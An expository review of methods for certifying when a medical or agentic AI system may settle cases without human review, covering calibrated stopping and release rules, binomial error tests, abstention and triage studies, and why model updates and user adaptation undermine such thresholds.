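An agent that orders tests also has to determine when it has enough information to make a diagnosis. *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) adds a separate rule for this to a diagnostic agent built on a small language model. After each step, a second model estimates the chance that the agent's current diagnosis is wrong. The rule accepts the diagnosis if that estimate is at or below a threshold τ. If the estimate is above τ, the rule lets the agent order its next test, or defers to a clinician once the agent has reached a fixed number of tests.

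Wu and Rus then test the complete rule against two requirements. At most 25% of the diagnoses it accepts may be wrong, and it must settle at least 70% of patients without deferring them. The second requirement prevents a rule from passing by deferring almost everyone. Each requirement has its own exact binomial test, and a rule must pass both.

The study used the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, each with one of nine diagnoses. When the agent decided for itself when to stop, it deferred no cases and misdiagnosed 30.8% of the 367 evaluation patients. With the new rule, it reached a diagnosis for about 79% of patients and was wrong on about 17% of those, while ordering fewer than half as many tests.

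More testing didn't make the agent more accurate. Its error rate was 28.3% from the patient's history alone, 27.5% after one test and 34.3% after all twelve. The record contained no result for most of the tests it requested. Any study of this kind has that limitation, because a record includes results only for tests that the original doctors ordered. A live agent would order different tests and see different evidence.

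The overall error rate also hides large differences between diagnoses. The table shows one run of the rule on the evaluation patients.

| Recorded diagnosis | Patients | Settled by the agent | Wrong | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 89 | 85 | 3 | 0.035 |
| Bowel obstruction | 51 | 42 | 2 | 0.048 |
| Pancreatitis | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0.333 |
| Diverticulitis | 26 | 18 | 9 | 0.500 |
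| Nonspecific abdominal pain | 17 | 10 | 10 | 1.000 |
| All nine diagnoses | 367 | 288 | 47 | 0.163 |

Pancreatitis, diverticulitis and nonspecific pain account for 19% of the settled patients and 60% of the errors. The agent wrongly gave a specific disease to all ten settled patients with nonspecific pain. Ten patients is a small group, but a true error rate below 74% would produce ten errors out of ten less than 5% of the time. The likely harm is unnecessary treatment for patients with nonspecific pain and a missed disease for patients with pancreatitis, and a single limit on all errors doesn't distinguish between these harms.

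Wu and Rus call their results exploratory because they had seen the calibration and evaluation labels during earlier development. When they redesigned the rule on 20 new splits of the development patients, it passed in only 6. A simpler version, which doesn't choose at random between several thresholds for each patient, passed in 15. The tolerance of one wrong diagnosis in four would also be far too high for sending patients home. The study's method for testing a stopping rule is sound, but its agent isn't ready to use one.

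### How much expert review certification takes

In many agent workflows, one model writes an answer, a second model (the verifier) scores it and suggests corrections, and the first model tries again. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) certify rules for releasing such answers without human review. Each rule sets a minimum verifier score and a maximum number of attempts. It releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score and passes the task to a person if no attempt does.

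Before deployment, the workflow runs on pilot tasks, each with a randomly chosen minimum score, and experts judge the answers that reach it. An exact binomial test then checks whether each candidate release rule's error rate is below the tolerance, with a correction for the number of rules. The method picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule is approved, people handle every task. The test remains valid even if later attempts depend on earlier feedback, because it uses only the final released answer.

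Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a 5% tolerance and 90% confidence. They used benchmark answers, corrected after review, in place of the experts' judgements. With 1,000 evaluations, the method automated an average of 2.5% of tasks, and with 5,000 it automated 24.2%. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

In any single run, the method usually approved either one particular rule or nothing, so the gradual improvement in the average mostly reflects how often it approved that rule. The rule required a perfect verifier score within ten attempts and released 25% of answers. The method approved it in 3 of 30 runs with 1,000 evaluations and in 29 of 30 with 5,000. More expert review therefore helped the team prove that the rule was safe, but hardly changed what the system could do safely.

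Most of the 5,000 evaluations were also for rules with lower minimum scores, which let far more answers through. The published rates imply that at most about 13% of the evaluations concerned answers with a perfect score. A team that had already chosen to accept only perfect scores could test that rule alone with 105 evaluations, allowing up to two errors. If the true error rate were 1.2%, the rule would pass about 87% of the time. The team would first need separate cases to choose the rule. Testing only a short list of candidate rules saves expert time here for the same reason it does with image classifiers.

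Verifier scores alone were a poor substitute for expert review. Rules that required three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 released over three-quarters of the answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those were wrong. Rules that required repeated perfect scores solved this problem but released at most 1.3% of answers.

Cho and Sun prove that the number of evaluations required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so halving the gap takes about four times as many. In one simulation, a gap of 5 percentage points needed 600 evaluations and a gap of 1 point needed 16,300. On a set of 1,676 harder financial questions, 800 evaluations weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5% tolerance. The guarantee covers all errors equally, so a hospital would need further evaluations to limit the dangerous ones.

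### Abstention and urgency without a calibrated rule

Consumer chatbots often rely on the model's own tendency to abstain, which tests have found unreliable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that lacked necessary information, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. A carefully written system prompt helped, so editing the prompt can change how often a model abstains.

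Judging urgency has also proved difficult. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on cases written by clinicians. The service under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, sometimes advising an appointment within a day or two instead of emergency care. Written cases test how a system handles a clear description, which real patients may not give.

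*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) measured that difference in a randomised study of 1,298 people. Given the full scenarios, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models to work through the scenarios named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without the models. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a threshold set on complete case descriptions would not have been tested on the messages people actually type, so the test has to include those people.

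At least one live service has let an AI act without a doctor reviewing each case. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors are to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system renews prescriptions in that class without review. Even if they found no errors in 250, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The task is also much narrower than triage, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

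### Why updates and users undo a threshold

As with answers from a fixed list, a new prompt or an update from the supplier voids the threshold, because the old calibration cases no longer represent what the system does. Chen and colleagues say this mismatch can arise from changes to the model, the program that splits answers into claims, or the wording of questions. The splitting step can also be fragile. The procedure in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes up to three attempts when the model returns a malformed list of claims. Wu and Rus therefore want a signed, dated record of the model, generation settings, thresholds, cost assumptions and analysis code before anyone opens the calibration labels.

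Retesting after an update takes more work for free text than for a classifier. A hospital can run a new version of an image classifier on its stored exams, because the patients' diagnoses are still valid. An expert's judgement of a written answer applies only to that answer, and the new version will write a different one, so experts have to review the new answers. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 answers takes about 167 hours. Agents are even harder to retest, because a new version may ask questions that the stored conversations don't cover.

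Users also change their behavior in response to the system. Patients who learn that mentioning chest pain always leads to an emergency referral may stop mentioning it, and clinicians may learn which phrases produce an answer instead of a deferral. Later messages then depend on how the system handled earlier ones, so the calibration cases and future cases are no longer exchangeable. People can also reword a question until they get an answer. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the threshold, five attempts have a 23% chance of producing at least one. A team should therefore count the whole conversation, including repeated attempts, as one case.

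### The argument over whether the practices transfer

The best argument that the practices transfer is that the statistics don't depend on images or fixed lists. To calculate a binomial bound, we only need to know whether the system released each answer and whether that answer was acceptable. Even if an agent asks many questions and revises its answer repeatedly, the patient's episode ends with one decision that a clinician can judge. The proofs by Wu and Rus and by Cho and Sun cover whole sequences of this kind, and neither requires the confidence score to be accurate. A poor score lowers the yield, but the test still detects when there are too many errors. Some outcomes can be assessed without judging the text, such as whether a patient advised to stay at home needed emergency surgery within a week.

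An error bound is useful only if the system, the standard of error and the patients stay as they were during the test. With free text, all three are unstable because suppliers replace models, experts disagree about which omissions matter, and users adapt to the answers they get. A hospital might finish reviewing several thousand conversations just as the supplier withdraws the model version that produced them. Old records can't shorten the work, because they don't contain answers to an agent's new questions. The most dangerous failures may also be too rare, or too unlike anything in the written standard, to appear in a test of affordable size.

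The first argument shows that a valid test exists, and the second shows that a hospital may be unable to repeat it often enough. The second argument is stronger when the system gives open-ended advice. A hospital can reduce the problem by letting an agent talk freely but allowing it to take only a few actions without review, such as booking a routine appointment or passing the patient to a nurse. The hospital can then set an error limit for each action and check the action against what later happened to the patient. A clinician would still have to read any written advice before the patient receives it.
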